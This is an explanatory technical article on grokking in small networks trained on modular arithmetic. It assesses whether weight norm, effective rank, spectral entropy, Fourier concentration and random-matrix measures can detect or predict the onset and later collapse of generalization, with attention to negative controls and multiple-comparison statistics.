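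Truong also copied networks at step 800, after memorization, and continued training them with their norms held at different values. With modulus 59, copies held at their current norm took a median of 7,200 further steps to generalize, compared with 24,162 for copies held 15% higher. Since each set of copies started from identical weights and underwent the same rescaling, the difference comes from the value of the norm.

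### Why a cause can be a poor alarm

In the clamping experiment, the weight norm controls how long the onset is delayed but doesn't show when it happens. In each run, the norm stays constant once the experimenters start holding it, whether the onset comes at step 1,492 or step 27,925. An alarm triggered by a fall in the norm would miss the onset in every one of these runs.

In free training the norm falls too slowly to show when a fast change happens. In the layered network for modulus 59, it fell 1.5% across most of the visible transition, from 55.0 when test accuracy reached 80% to 54.2 when accuracy reached 95%. The norm at onset varies by about as much between training shares, so an alarm set at a norm of 54.6 could fire before or after the whole rise in accuracy.

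The weight norm at onset also depends on the settings. With weight decays of 3, 1 and 0.3, it was about 49, 55 and 63. It also increased with the modulus, from 42 for modulus 29 to 67 for modulus 97. An experimenter would have to train a network with the same settings to the end before knowing which norm to watch for.

The norm is more useful for estimating how long a run will take. If a network without layer normalization has memorized its examples and its norm is falling very slowly, the delay law gives a reason to expect a long wait or to raise the weight decay. This estimate does not show that the network's method has begun to change.

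### Generalizing while the norm grows

In some networks the weight norm rises instead of falling. This happened in the networks with squared activations that Mehendale and Chopra trained using squared error. Random initialization gives the first weight matrix a norm of about 158. In the three seeds they examined most closely, the norm averaged 726 at step 20,000, after the networks had generalized, and 1,040 at step 100,000. A rule that waits for a 25% drop would have missed the transition, which came at about step 12,600.

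Weight decay wasn't needed either. The onset came at step 12,700 on average without it, and at step 13,400 with a decay of 0.1, ten times the usual setting for these networks. The preference for small weights therefore can't be what makes these networks generalize. This doesn't hold for the original transformer, which uses cross-entropy and much stronger decay. When Nanda and colleagues removed the decay, that transformer memorized without generalizing.

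The late growth of the norm in these networks depends on a tiny constant that AdamW adds to the gradient size before dividing each update by the sum. Once the gradients are small enough, that constant determines the size of the steps. When Mehendale and Chopra continued the three runs from step 20,000 with a constant 100 times larger, the norm of the first matrix shrank from 726 to 658 instead of growing to 1,040. Whether the norm grows or shrinks after generalization is therefore a poor guide to what the network has learned.

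*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also reports grokking without weight decay while the norm increases. In those experiments, test accuracy later fell back to chance although training accuracy stayed perfect.

### Fluctuations in the norm log

Even if the norm's level is a poor detector, its small changes between logged steps might carry information. Karlov and Kravatskiy tested this on the original transformer architecture, trained on addition modulo 113 or on combining permutations, and included control runs without weight decay.

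Their measure estimates how many independent quantities are needed to describe the recent movements of the norm.

1. Take 60 consecutive values from the log, subtract their average and divide by their standard deviation, so that the level of the norm no longer matters.
2. Cut the values into overlapping pieces of ten and treat each piece as a point in ten-dimensional space.
3. Compare the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours, leaving out pieces that are close in time. If doubling the distance takes in about twice as many neighbours, the points lie along a curve and the estimate is 1. If it takes in four times as many, they lie on a surface and the estimate is 2.

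In Karlov and Kravatskiy's main example of modular addition, the estimate rose as test accuracy improved, then fell near the end of that improvement. But when they compared the estimate during the rise from 10% to 90% accuracy with its values just before and after, it was highest during the rise in only two of six runs. When they defined the rise as 20% to 80%, only one of the six showed a peak. The estimate also varied in the control run for modular addition, where test accuracy stayed low.

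They then looked for a brief dip around the time of generalization, and this at first gave a better result. They tried 26 combinations of settings for the estimate, such as the number of values in each piece. With 24 of them, every run that grokked had a deeper dip than any control.

But a steady fall in the norm can produce such a dip even if the fluctuations don't change. When values drift along a nearly straight line, the pieces they form also lie nearly along a line, which pulls the estimate towards 1. When Karlov and Kravatskiy subtracted a straight line from each window before computing the estimate, none of the 26 combinations separated the two groups.

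The dip therefore depended on the trend in the norm. The controls had no weight decay, so their norms would have followed a different trend whether or not they generalized. A fairer comparison would use networks with the same weight decay that never generalize. The search for the dip also used the generalization step to choose where to look and included the 2,000 steps after it, so the dip would not have provided a warning even if it had separated the generalizing networks from the controls.

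## Weight rank and spectral entropy: studies that disagree on the order

The weight norm measures how large the weights are, while effective rank measures how many directions they use. Effective rank should fall when a network replaces thousands of memorized answers with a few waves. Several studies report this fall but disagree about when it happens. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that generalization coincides with the minimization of effective rank, even with 90% of the data and no weight decay. Others place the fall mostly after the onset of generalization, and one paper reports that a closely related quantity, spectral entropy, drops about 1,000 steps before the onset.

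### Counting directions

To get a matrix's effective rank, divide its singular values (the strengths of the simple pieces that make up the matrix) by their total, so that they become shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Effective rank is e raised to the entropy of the singular values' shares of their sum. A matrix with exactly k nonzero singular values, all equal, has an effective rank of k. Some studies square the singular values first, which makes weak directions count for less. Spectral entropy is the entropy itself. Here it is computed from the squared singular values and divided by the logarithm of the number of directions, so it lies between 0 and 1.

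| Singular values | Effective rank | Effective rank from squares | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.66 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Shrinking all singular values by the same factor changes none of these numbers. Weight decay can still lower the effective rank indirectly. Random starting weights spread over all directions, and as they fade, the few directions the network has learned make up a larger share of the remaining weights.

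The same formulas apply to a network's activity. An experimenter records a layer's outputs for many input pairs, subtracts their average and treats the resulting table as a matrix.

### The fall in the 29 transformers

This fading of the starting weights makes the drop in rank harder to time. In the transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained, it lowered the effective rank of the weights into the neurons to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network went on to generalize. The rank levelled off, then dropped again. They therefore looked for the second drop only after step 4,000, when the starting weights had almost disappeared.

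The second drop started 1,888 ± 992 steps before the 95% onset and was steepest 905 ± 506 steps after it. Its start gives no early warning, because test accuracy averaged 34% by then and had passed 10% in 28 of the 29 runs. Across seeds, the timing of the steepest point had a correlation of 0.99 with the timing of the onset. On the 15 held-out seeds, the steepest point came 850 ± 524 steps after the onset.

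Comparing different runs at the same step supports this link. At step 10,000, 17 of the transformers had not reached their onset and 12 had. An average of 77 directions held 99% of the squared strength of the weights into the neurons in the first group, compared with 43 in the second. Training time can't explain the difference, because all of them had trained for the same number of steps.

The share of the compression that comes before the onset depends on where measurement starts. It is 68% when measured from step 0, which includes the decay of the initial weights, and 37% for the second drop alone.

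### A fall that the optimizer produces

In all 15 seeds of the networks with squared activations, effective rank started to fall after the onset, with a delay of 6,367 ± 3,248 steps. Mehendale and Chopra date the start of the fall to the first step at which the rank is 1% below its highest value so far. The total fall was small, from about 116 directions to 104 by step 100,000. These networks spread their weights over most of the 48 frequencies, so there is little reason to expect their general solution to have a low rank.

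The late fall in effective rank depends on the same tiny constant in AdamW that determined whether the weight norm grew. In the runs that Mehendale and Chopra continued with a larger constant, effective rank rose from 115.1 to 117.8 instead of falling to 104.8. Test accuracy stayed at 100% either way. Raising the weight decay tenfold barely moved the onset but reduced the later fall in rank from about 10% to 0.5%. The long lag therefore reflects when the optimizer enlarges a few directions, long after the network can add, and gives little evidence about when the general method forms.

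### Capping the rank from the start

If a network could generalize only after its weights became low-rank, imposing a low rank from the start should make it generalize sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by replacing a weight matrix W with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the product has rank at most r.

Writing a matrix as a product also changes how it learns, even when r is large enough to impose no limit. The fair comparison is therefore with a factorized control, a product AB at full rank. The squared-activation networks show how much this matters:

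| First-layer weights | Average onset |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 12,483 |
| Product, no limit (control) | 1,667 |
| Product, at most 64 directions | 2,450 |
| Product, at most 32 directions | 4,133 |

A cap of 32 directions seems to make generalization three times faster than with the ordinary matrix, but it makes generalization about two and a half times slower than with the control. The factorization causes the speed-up, and the cap reduces it.

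In the transformer, factorization slowed learning instead. Mehendale and Chopra suggest this is because weight decay on A and B penalizes the sum of W's singular values, which pushes W towards low rank, and this transformer's weight decay is strong. The table gives the results for five seeds per setting, with the onset averaged over the runs that generalized.

| Limit | Weights into the neurons: runs, onset | Embedding: runs, onset |
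|---|---|---|
| No limit (control) | 5 of 5, 14,100 | 5 of 5, 18,050 |
| 32 directions | 5 of 5, 14,350 | 1 of 5, 15,750 |
| 24 directions | 4 of 5, 16,312 | 4 of 5, 16,312 |
| 16 directions | 3 of 5, 16,417 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 directions | 1 of 5, 12,500 | 0 of 5 |

In the control, which used an ordinary matrix in both places, all five transformers generalized, at step 10,500 on average. The finished network needs only about 13 directions in the weights into the neurons and 8 in the embedding, so most of these caps were high enough to allow the solution, but they still didn't help. In some of the settings with a lower average than the control, only one run in five generalized. With so few seeds, embeddings with 24 directions may have worked better than those with 32 only by chance.

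The failures may occur because an embedding limited to 16 directions can hold only eight frequencies at a time. An ordinary embedding starts with a little of all 48 frequencies and can keep whichever grow fastest.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. The rank caps are good evidence that high rank isn't what delays grokking, but they don't test whether removing directions during the transition, once the general circuit exists, would speed it up.

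### Reading the rank at the onset

A second problem is that if rank keeps falling after the onset, its value at the onset does not describe the finished solution. Truong examined this in July 2026 in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*. The main experiment trains a simple layered network with a learned embedding on addition or multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps. Truong defined the onset as the point where test accuracy reaches 90%, held the weight norm at chosen multiples of the value an unconstrained run had at onset, and computed the effective rank of the embedding from its squared singular values.

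Wherever the network fully generalized, the rank kept falling after the onset, and its value at the onset was typically three to five times its final value. The rank at the onset can also hide differences between networks. On addition, networks held at 1.00 and 1.05 times the free norm had similar effective ranks at the onset, about 46 and 48, but after long training the ranks were 42 and 12. The networks at 1.00 never got past about 99% test accuracy and never compressed.

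The overstatement was smaller in a one-layer transformer, at 1.3 to 1.5 times. Truong also found an overstatement with other measures of rank and in other weight matrices.

Truong dates compression to the first step after the onset at which 90% of the remaining fall is complete. This came 18,000 steps after the onset for addition, 17,000 for multiplication and about 27,000 in the transformer. Because the search begins at the onset, the lag can't be negative. Its length also depends on the threshold used to mark the end of the fall. For addition, the lag is 11,500 steps at 80% and 24,750 at 95%. A fall that is fastest near the onset and takes another 18,000 steps to reach the 90% mark would fit both Truong's account and the view it is meant to correct, that low rank and generalization coincide.

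### The effect of layer normalization

In a separate experiment with ordinary weight decay, Truong measured how much of the embedding's total compression, counted from the starting weights, was complete by the onset. The share was 0.87 in a transformer without layer normalization and 0.66 in the simple network. Adding only layer normalization to the transformer cut its share to 0.25. The overstatement at the onset grew from about 1.5 times to 3.2 times.

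The 0.87 is reasonably close to the result for Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, which also have no layer normalization. In those, 78% of the embedding's compression was complete at the onset, counted the same way. The 0.25 is less certain because the experiment used few seeds and runs of at most 60,000 steps. Truong relies on the direction of the change, not its exact size.

The reason for the change is unknown. Layer normalization makes the scale of its input irrelevant, so the network might be able to answer correctly before its embedding has compressed. Truong tested this idea, with a test specified in advance, by adding only a rescaling step to the embedding's output. The share of compression complete at the onset was 0.90, which rules out that version of the explanation. Because of the change, a detector that uses an embedding-rank threshold chosen on the original architecture could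 fire at a quite different stage in a standard transformer with layer normalization.

Even the final rank can mislead. With weak decay, some of the simple networks generalized at a rank of about 22 and stayed there for a while before their rank fell to about 4 as their weight norm doubled. The squared-activation networks showed a similar late fall, also with a growing norm, but nobody has tested whether AdamW's constant is responsible in the simple networks too.

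### The claim that entropy falls first

Three months before the audit, a paper with the same first author reported the opposite order. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained ten one-layer transformers on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97. They used 512 training pairs to measure the spectral entropy of the 128 activations just before the output layer. Their main claim is that the entropy crosses a fixed threshold of 0.609 in every run, on average 1,020 steps before test accuracy reaches 99%.

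The entropy started near 0.78, which corresponds to an effective rank of about 44. The threshold of 0.609 corresponds to an effective rank of about 19. But 0.609 is also the average entropy at the onset of generalization, the step when accuracy reaches 99%. A typical run therefore crosses the threshold at the onset, and a run with above-average entropy at the onset crosses it later. In five replication runs, the entropy at the onset was 0.607, 0.617, 0.555, 0.654 and 0.621, so three of the five were still above the threshold when they generalized.

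The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which fires when the entropy has dropped by more than 0.05 within five evaluations. This rule fired before 99% accuracy in all ten runs, so the sudden drop is a regularity in this setup. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects, it fired before the onset in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to these networks generalizing too soon for the window.

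Measuring a lead up to the point where test accuracy reaches 99% also makes it look longer than it would to someone watching the accuracy rise. If accuracy rises as gradually here as in the 29 transformers, it is already rising when the entropy suddenly drops.

Truong and colleagues also predict the onset from the gap between the current entropy and 0.609. The average error on runs left out of the fit was 3.2% at the last evaluation before the onset. That evaluation came at most 200 steps before the onset, so guessing that the onset was immediate would have been wrong by about 1.4% of the average onset step.

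### Mixing the activations

To test whether the fall in entropy matters for generalization, Truong and colleagues mixed 90% of each example's activations with 10% of the next example's during training. They trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss after mixing. The average onset moved from step 14,360 to step 19,420, a delay they report as 5,020 steps (p = 0.044).

That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only delays as evidence. A two-sided test would double it to about 0.09. A larger experiment, which also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of undisturbed runs, gives better evidence of a delay. In that experiment, 28 of 30 networks generalized, on average 8,304 steps later than the undisturbed ones (p = 0.00005).

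The delay is probably real, but there are several reasons to doubt that entropy caused it. Mixing doesn't directly raise the entropy. Neighbouring examples in a random batch are unrelated, so mixing multiplies the variance of the activations by the same factor in every direction (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), which leaves spectral entropy unchanged. Mixing can therefore affect entropy only through the way the altered loss changes training.

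The altered loss also makes the task harder, because the network has to answer one problem from activations that contain part of another. This added difficulty could slow learning regardless of what happens to the entropy. The norm-matched runs rule out a change in the norm as the explanation, but they don't rule out the added difficulty. Truong and colleagues acknowledge possible side effects on the gradients and the optimizer, and call their evidence interventional rather than fully causal.

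All ten networks in the first mixing experiment generalized. If mixing kept their entropy above the threshold, as the paper reports, then crossing the threshold isn't necessary for generalization. If their entropy did cross it, mixing only delayed both the crossing and generalization.

### How much the definitions explain

Most of the disagreement comes from dating different points on a falling curve.

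| Quantity | Point dated | Accuracy mark | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, rank of weights into neurons | start of second drop | 95% | 1,888 before |
| Transformer, rank of weights into neurons | steepest fall | 95% | 905 after |
| Squared activations, rank of first-layer weights | start of fall | 95% | 6,367 after |
| Simple network, rank of embedding | 90% of remaining fall | 90% | 17,000–18,000 after |
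| Transformer, rank of embedding | 90% of remaining fall | 90% | about 27,000 after |
| Transformer, entropy of activations | sudden drop | 99% | 1,020 before |

The first two rows describe the same curve in the same runs but differ by about 2,800 steps. That is more than the roughly 1,900 steps between the entropy's lead and the lag of the steepest fall in rank, so these two results need not conflict.

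The choice of accuracy threshold explains much less of the disagreement. Raising it from 90% to 99% increased the lag for addition in the simple network from 18,000 to 20,000 steps. In the 29 transformers, a different threshold would probably shift a lead by hundreds of steps.

The effect of measuring weights rather than activations is harder to determine, because none of these studies timed both in the same runs. But weight measures don't always change after accuracy does. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) tracked how strongly the weights' squared singular values concentrate in a few directions, in 12 runs on modular arithmetic. They dated both concentration and accuracy by the first logged step at which the smoothed curve had covered 80% of its eventual change. Concentration led accuracy by a median of 360 steps.

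Because the same rule picks the point on both curves, the choice of point can't explain that lead. The choice of matrix still could, since different parts of a network can compress at different times. Shihab and colleagues define their measure for a product of two attention matrices, while Mehendale and Chopra timed the compression of the weights into the neurons.

### Formation or cleanup

In the 29 transformers, the second drop in rank starts at about the time restricted loss has fallen halfway, but it is steepest almost 2,000 steps after excluded loss has risen halfway. The rank of the weights into the neurons therefore mainly shows when a late part of cleanup happens.

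Weight decay could account for the delay. The number of directions in this matrix that the outputs depend on falls mostly before the onset. Once the outputs no longer depend on a direction, nothing maintains it, and weight decay of 0.1% per step halves its strength in about 700 steps. The matrix would therefore still contain directions that the outputs no longer depend on, and its rank would fall later than the number of directions they do depend on.

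Spectral entropy seems to change during both circuit formation and cleanup. Truong and colleagues measured how closely the ten main directions of the activations follow waves in a + b. This alignment rose from about 0.25 after memorization to about 0.62 at the onset while the entropy slowly fell, with an average correlation of −0.82 over five runs. The slow decline looks like circuit formation, although any two steadily drifting curves would be correlated. The sudden drop in entropy more likely marks cleanup. It comes much closer to the rise in accuracy, where excluded loss climbs steeply in the 29 transformers. The concentration measure of Shihab and colleagues, with its lead of 360 steps, probably marks cleanup too.

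In Truong's audit, the embedding finishes compressing after both phases, when test accuracy has long been high. In the original run, the embedding also settled only after cleanup had ended.

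## Networks that memorize and never generalize

The lead times reported for rank and entropy come from runs that generalized. In such runs, generalization follows every early alarm, so even an alarm set to fire at a fixed step looks like a good detector. An alarm at step 5,000 would have preceded generalization in all 29 transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained to generalization, by an average of 6,914 steps.

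A signal that changes steadily works much like that clock. One common rule fires when a signal rises three standard deviations above its average over a baseline window at the start of training. A signal that rises in a straight line crosses this threshold at 1.37 times the window's length, or near step 6,800 for a 5,000-step window. The slope doesn't change the crossing time, because a steeper line has a proportionally larger standard deviation. The rule therefore fires at the same step whether or not the network ever generalizes.

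Negative controls can expose such a detector. These are runs that memorize without generalizing, so any alarm in them counts as false.

### What each control can rule out

Random labels are the strictest control, because shuffling the answers leaves no rule to discover. If a signal also rises in networks trained on them, it can't be specific to learning addition. The absence of a rise is harder to interpret, since memorizing random answers is a different task. Mehendale and Chopra trained five random-label networks with one hidden layer and squared activations. These networks reached 90% training accuracy near step 7,300 but ended at 84%, whereas the networks that learned addition fitted all their training examples.

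Runs with weak weight decay use the real task, but their starting weights fade more slowly. At a learning rate of 0.001, about 2% of a starting weight is left after 4,000 steps with a decay of 1, compared with 30% for a decay of 0.3 and 67% for a decay of 0.1. A signal that only reflects this fading could be absent from the weak-decay runs and so be mistaken for a detector of generalization.

The most closely matched controls are seeds that never generalize under the same settings as the successful ones, but they are rare. Mehendale and Chopra had one among 30 transformers. They added six transformers with weight decays of 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of seven controls.

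"Never generalizes" means only that a run didn't generalize within its training budget. The failed seed ended at 8% test accuracy after 25,000 steps, well above the 1% expected by chance, and the slowest successful seed had its onset at step 21,000. With more training, the failed seed might have generalized, and a false alarm in that run would then have been a correct prediction with a long lead. Detector tests could flag runs that end too early to judge, as Truong's audit of rank measurements does.

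An experimenter can also prevent generalization by choosing which examples to train on. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) splits the table for addition modulo 97 so that related entries, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, always end up on the same side. A random split does this for only about half of them. The training set keeps its usual size but carries less information, because the second of two related entries adds little. With unchanged training settings, the network didn't generalize, but the loss spikes known as slingshots still appeared, so a detector based on those spikes would have raised a false alarm.

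### Fourier concentration fires in every control

Mehendale and Chopra tested several signals on both successful runs and controls, including Fourier concentration, which measures how closely each hidden unit's weights follow a single wave. For each unit, they took the Fourier transform of its weights over the 97 numbers and scaled the squared magnitudes to add up to 1. They then summed the squares of these shares and averaged the sums over all units.

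A unit with a single wave scores 1/2, because the transform splits the wave equally between frequencies k and 97 − k. A unit with two equally strong waves scores 1/4, and one with unstructured weights scores about 0.02 to 0.03. In the transformer, the same calculation applies to the 128 embedding dimensions.

The table gives results for alarms at three standard deviations above the baseline. Spectral concentration is a similar measure computed from the singular values of the weights into the neurons. For the transformers, the count of early alarms includes only seeds whose onset came after the baseline window.

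| Network and signal | Baseline window | Early | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared activations, Fourier concentration | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| Transformer, Fourier concentration | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
| Transformer, Fourier concentration | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| Transformer, Fourier concentration | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 1,000 |
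| Transformer, spectral concentration | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 1,625 |
| Transformer, spectral concentration | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 750 |
| Squared activations, gradient norm | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| Squared activations, gradient norm | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Squared activations, gradient norm | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |

Fourier concentration has no value as an alarm because it fires in every network, including the controls. It would look excellent if judged only on runs that generalized. Even in the transformers, its lead depends mainly on the baseline window. Lengthening the window from 2,500 to 5,000 steps shortened the median lead by 2,375 steps.

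The alarms in the transformer controls may not be entirely false. Those networks ended with test accuracies of 2% to 13%, so some may have started to build a general circuit without finishing it. A partial circuit can't explain the alarms in the random-label networks, which had no general rule to learn. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that Fourier concentration tracks the progress of training, not an approaching onset.

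The alarm rule contributes to the problem because it responds to any rise that is large compared with the baseline noise, even if the rise is small in absolute terms. A threshold on the level of concentration might separate the groups better. The networks with squared activations that generalized ended with a concentration near 0.46. An experimenter would have to choose the threshold on one set of runs and test it on another.

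### A fall in rank that separates the groups too late

Effective rank distinguishes the groups much better. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank of the weights into the neurons fell by about 60% in the transformers that generalized and by 15–23% in the seven that didn't. At its steepest, the fall was also two to five times faster in the transformers that generalized. In the networks with squared activations, the rank fell by 10.5% after training on addition and by 1.1% after training on random labels.

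But this difference appears too late to serve as a warning. The successful transformers typically lost about 60% of their rank, and only about 37% of that fall came before the onset. At its onset, a typical run had therefore lost about 22% of its rank, about as much as the controls lost by the end of training. An alarm with a threshold high enough to avoid going off in any of the seven controls would go off around the onset, when test accuracy is already 95%.

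Comparing networks at the same step shows the same limitation. At step 5,000, before any transformer had generalized, 99% of the squared strength of these weights lay in an average of 73.5 directions for the seeds that later generalized, and in 75 for the failed seed with the same settings. By step 20,000, the average for the successful seeds had fallen to 21, while the failed seed had 78.

### One success among 63

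Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of metric, baseline window and threshold on the networks with squared activations. Only one gave an early alarm in all 15 successful runs and no alarm in any of the five random-label runs. It used the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient), a window of 5,000 steps and a threshold of three standard deviations. They call the result exploratory because they tried so many combinations.

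The neighbouring rows of the table give reason to doubt that this signal reliably precedes generalization, because its results depend too much on the choice of window. With half the window, it fired in every control. With twice the window, it was early in only three of the 15 successful runs, and it also fired in three of the five controls.

A detector can also easily be early in all 15 runs, because their onsets were within a few hundred steps of each other. Any alarm that regularly fires between the end of the baseline window and about step 12,000 does this, so the five controls are the main obstacle.

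A detector that fires in half of all non-generalizing runs has a 1 in 32 chance of not firing in any of five such runs. Of 63 such detectors, about two would fire in none of the five on average. If the detectors were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − (31/32)⁶³, or 86%. If only 21 of the 63 were early in every successful run, the chance that at least one of those 21 fired in none of the five would still be 49%.

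These figures are rough because the 63 combinations share metrics and runs, so they amount to fewer than 63 separate attempts. But the five controls probably resemble each other, which makes a clean result more likely by chance.

Five controls would be too few even to test a single detector chosen in advance. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 45% raises no alarm on any of the five about 5% of the time. With 11 controls, if 63 independent detectors each gave a false alarm half the time, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would drop to about 3%.

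The gradient-norm rule needs a test on new runs, preferably with onsets far apart. Karlov and Kravatskiy show why the spread in onsets matters. They tried to detect when they had frozen layers, pruned weights or lowered the learning rate in an image classifier. They set each threshold above the largest change in the control runs, then tested it on new runs.

When every intervention came at the same step, a rule based on the dimension estimate for the weight-norm log missed only one strong intervention and raised no false alarms. When the timing varied, it missed some interventions and raised false alarms in unchanged runs. A simpler rule, based on the average change between successive weight norms, then caught every intervention without a false alarm.

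### Comparing distributions of training signals

The detector that Wang and colleagues tested tracks how the network's confidence is distributed over its training examples.

1. Every two steps, record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer on each of 100 fixed training examples.
2. Summarize the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5% point to the 95% point. These keep the shape of the distribution, which an average would hide.
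3. Over a window of steps, fit a linear rule that predicts each short stretch of quantiles from the one before it, and keep only the rule's main components.
4. Start the rule at the beginning of the window, let it predict the rest, and divide the size of its errors by the size of the recorded values.

The result is called the residual. It is high when the distribution changes in a way that a simple linear rule can't follow.

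In the test with five runs that grokked and twelve that didn't, the most sensitive rule lengthened the median lead from 1,068 steps to 1,774 but fired in nearly every control. Wang and colleagues' chosen rule raised four alarms before the onset of generalization and six in runs that didn't generalize. So 40% of its alarms were correct, only slightly above the 29% of test runs that generalized.

These rates are very uncertain because the test was small. The 95% interval is 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate and 28% to over 99% for the share of runs caught.

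The controls weren't all pure memorizers. Runs without weight decay averaged 33% test accuracy when training stopped at step 6,000. Wang and colleagues note that some runs without decay generalized only after step 500,000. Some alarms counted as false may therefore have come during a slow transition.

The difference in weight decay also makes the groups easy to tell apart by other measures. Wang and colleagues paired runs that grokked with runs that didn't, from a pool of 22, and measured how often the grokked run scored higher. It did in 98% of pairs when the score was the maximum weight norm, but in only 41%, worse than chance, when the score was the maximum residual. A different score based on residual alarms had reached 93% in the main test. Because weight decay strongly affects the norm, the norm's success may partly reflect differences in the training settings.

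The norm did worse as an alarm. Wang and colleagues set each signal's threshold on one group of seeds, aiming for a 50% false-alarm rate, and tested it on another. The residual detected three of four successful runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, while the norm detected none.

The residual alarm was also used to control training by halving the learning rate when it fired. This didn't reliably make generalization happen earlier, and it prevented grokking in one of ten runs. Halving the rate at a fixed or random step never prevented grokking.

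### When generalization is lost again

Some networks generalize and later lose the ability. They then resemble the memorizing controls, with perfect training accuracy and much poorer test accuracy. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, first described this collapse, which they call anti-grokking, in a network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Without weight decay, the network's test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and fell to about 50% by ten million.

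*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* extends the finding to a modular-addition transformer with the original architecture. Average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. That is still far above chance, which is below 1% on this task, although the paper's abstract describes a collapse to chance. The digit network collapsed without any weight decay, so the collapse differs from the relapse that weight decay causes when the training set is too small.

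The main signal of the collapse is a count of what Prakash and Martin call correlation traps. To find them, they randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, and compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. If the entries behave like ordinary random numbers with variance σ², nearly all the eigenvalues lie below

λ₊ = σ² (1 + √(M/N))²

A trap is an eigenvalue clearly above this edge. Shuffling destroys any arrangement of the weights, so a trap must come from the values themselves. In a 200 × 200 matrix the edge is 4σ², and a single weight more than about 28 times the typical size is enough to push an eigenvalue above it.

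On both tasks, there were few or no traps before and during generalization, and traps appeared with the collapse. On modular addition, the average count rose to about four. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, found the same pattern in a language-model-style transformer that learned to combine facts.

A second measure, the exponent α, also changes during the collapse. It describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare in the unshuffled matrix. On modular addition, α was close to 2 at peak test accuracy. During the collapse, it rose above 2 on addition but fell to an average of 1.1 in the digit network, so an alarm triggered by a fall in α would miss the collapse on addition.

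Prakash and Martin compared the other measures only on the digit network, where none clearly marked the collapse. Weight norm and activation sparsity (the share of inactive neurons) kept rising, as they had before generalization. Weight entropy and a measure of sensitivity to deleted weights showed no distinct change when test accuracy fell.

The cause of the traps is less clear. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* points to extreme single weights, which appeared in the digit network during the collapse. But in the later experiments, setting the largest weights to zero at one collapsed checkpoint reduced the trap count only from 38.2 to 22.8, so a few extreme weights don't explain all the traps. Subtracting each layer's average weight left 36.4 traps, so a shift in the average doesn't explain them either.

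In one collapsed network, continued training with trap removal raised test accuracy from 50% to 64%, while ordinary training left it at 51%. A simpler change, repeatedly editing the largest weights, achieved more than half of the gain from trap removal, raising accuracy to 59%.

Prakash and Martin use the period before generalization as their negative control, because accuracy looks similar there. But that period always comes first, so any quantity that starts to grow late in training would pass this test. A better control is a network that trains equally long and keeps its ability to generalize. Their digit network with weight decay comes close, since its test accuracy fell only slightly. It still developed three traps, so traps alone don't show that a network has lost much of its ability to generalize.
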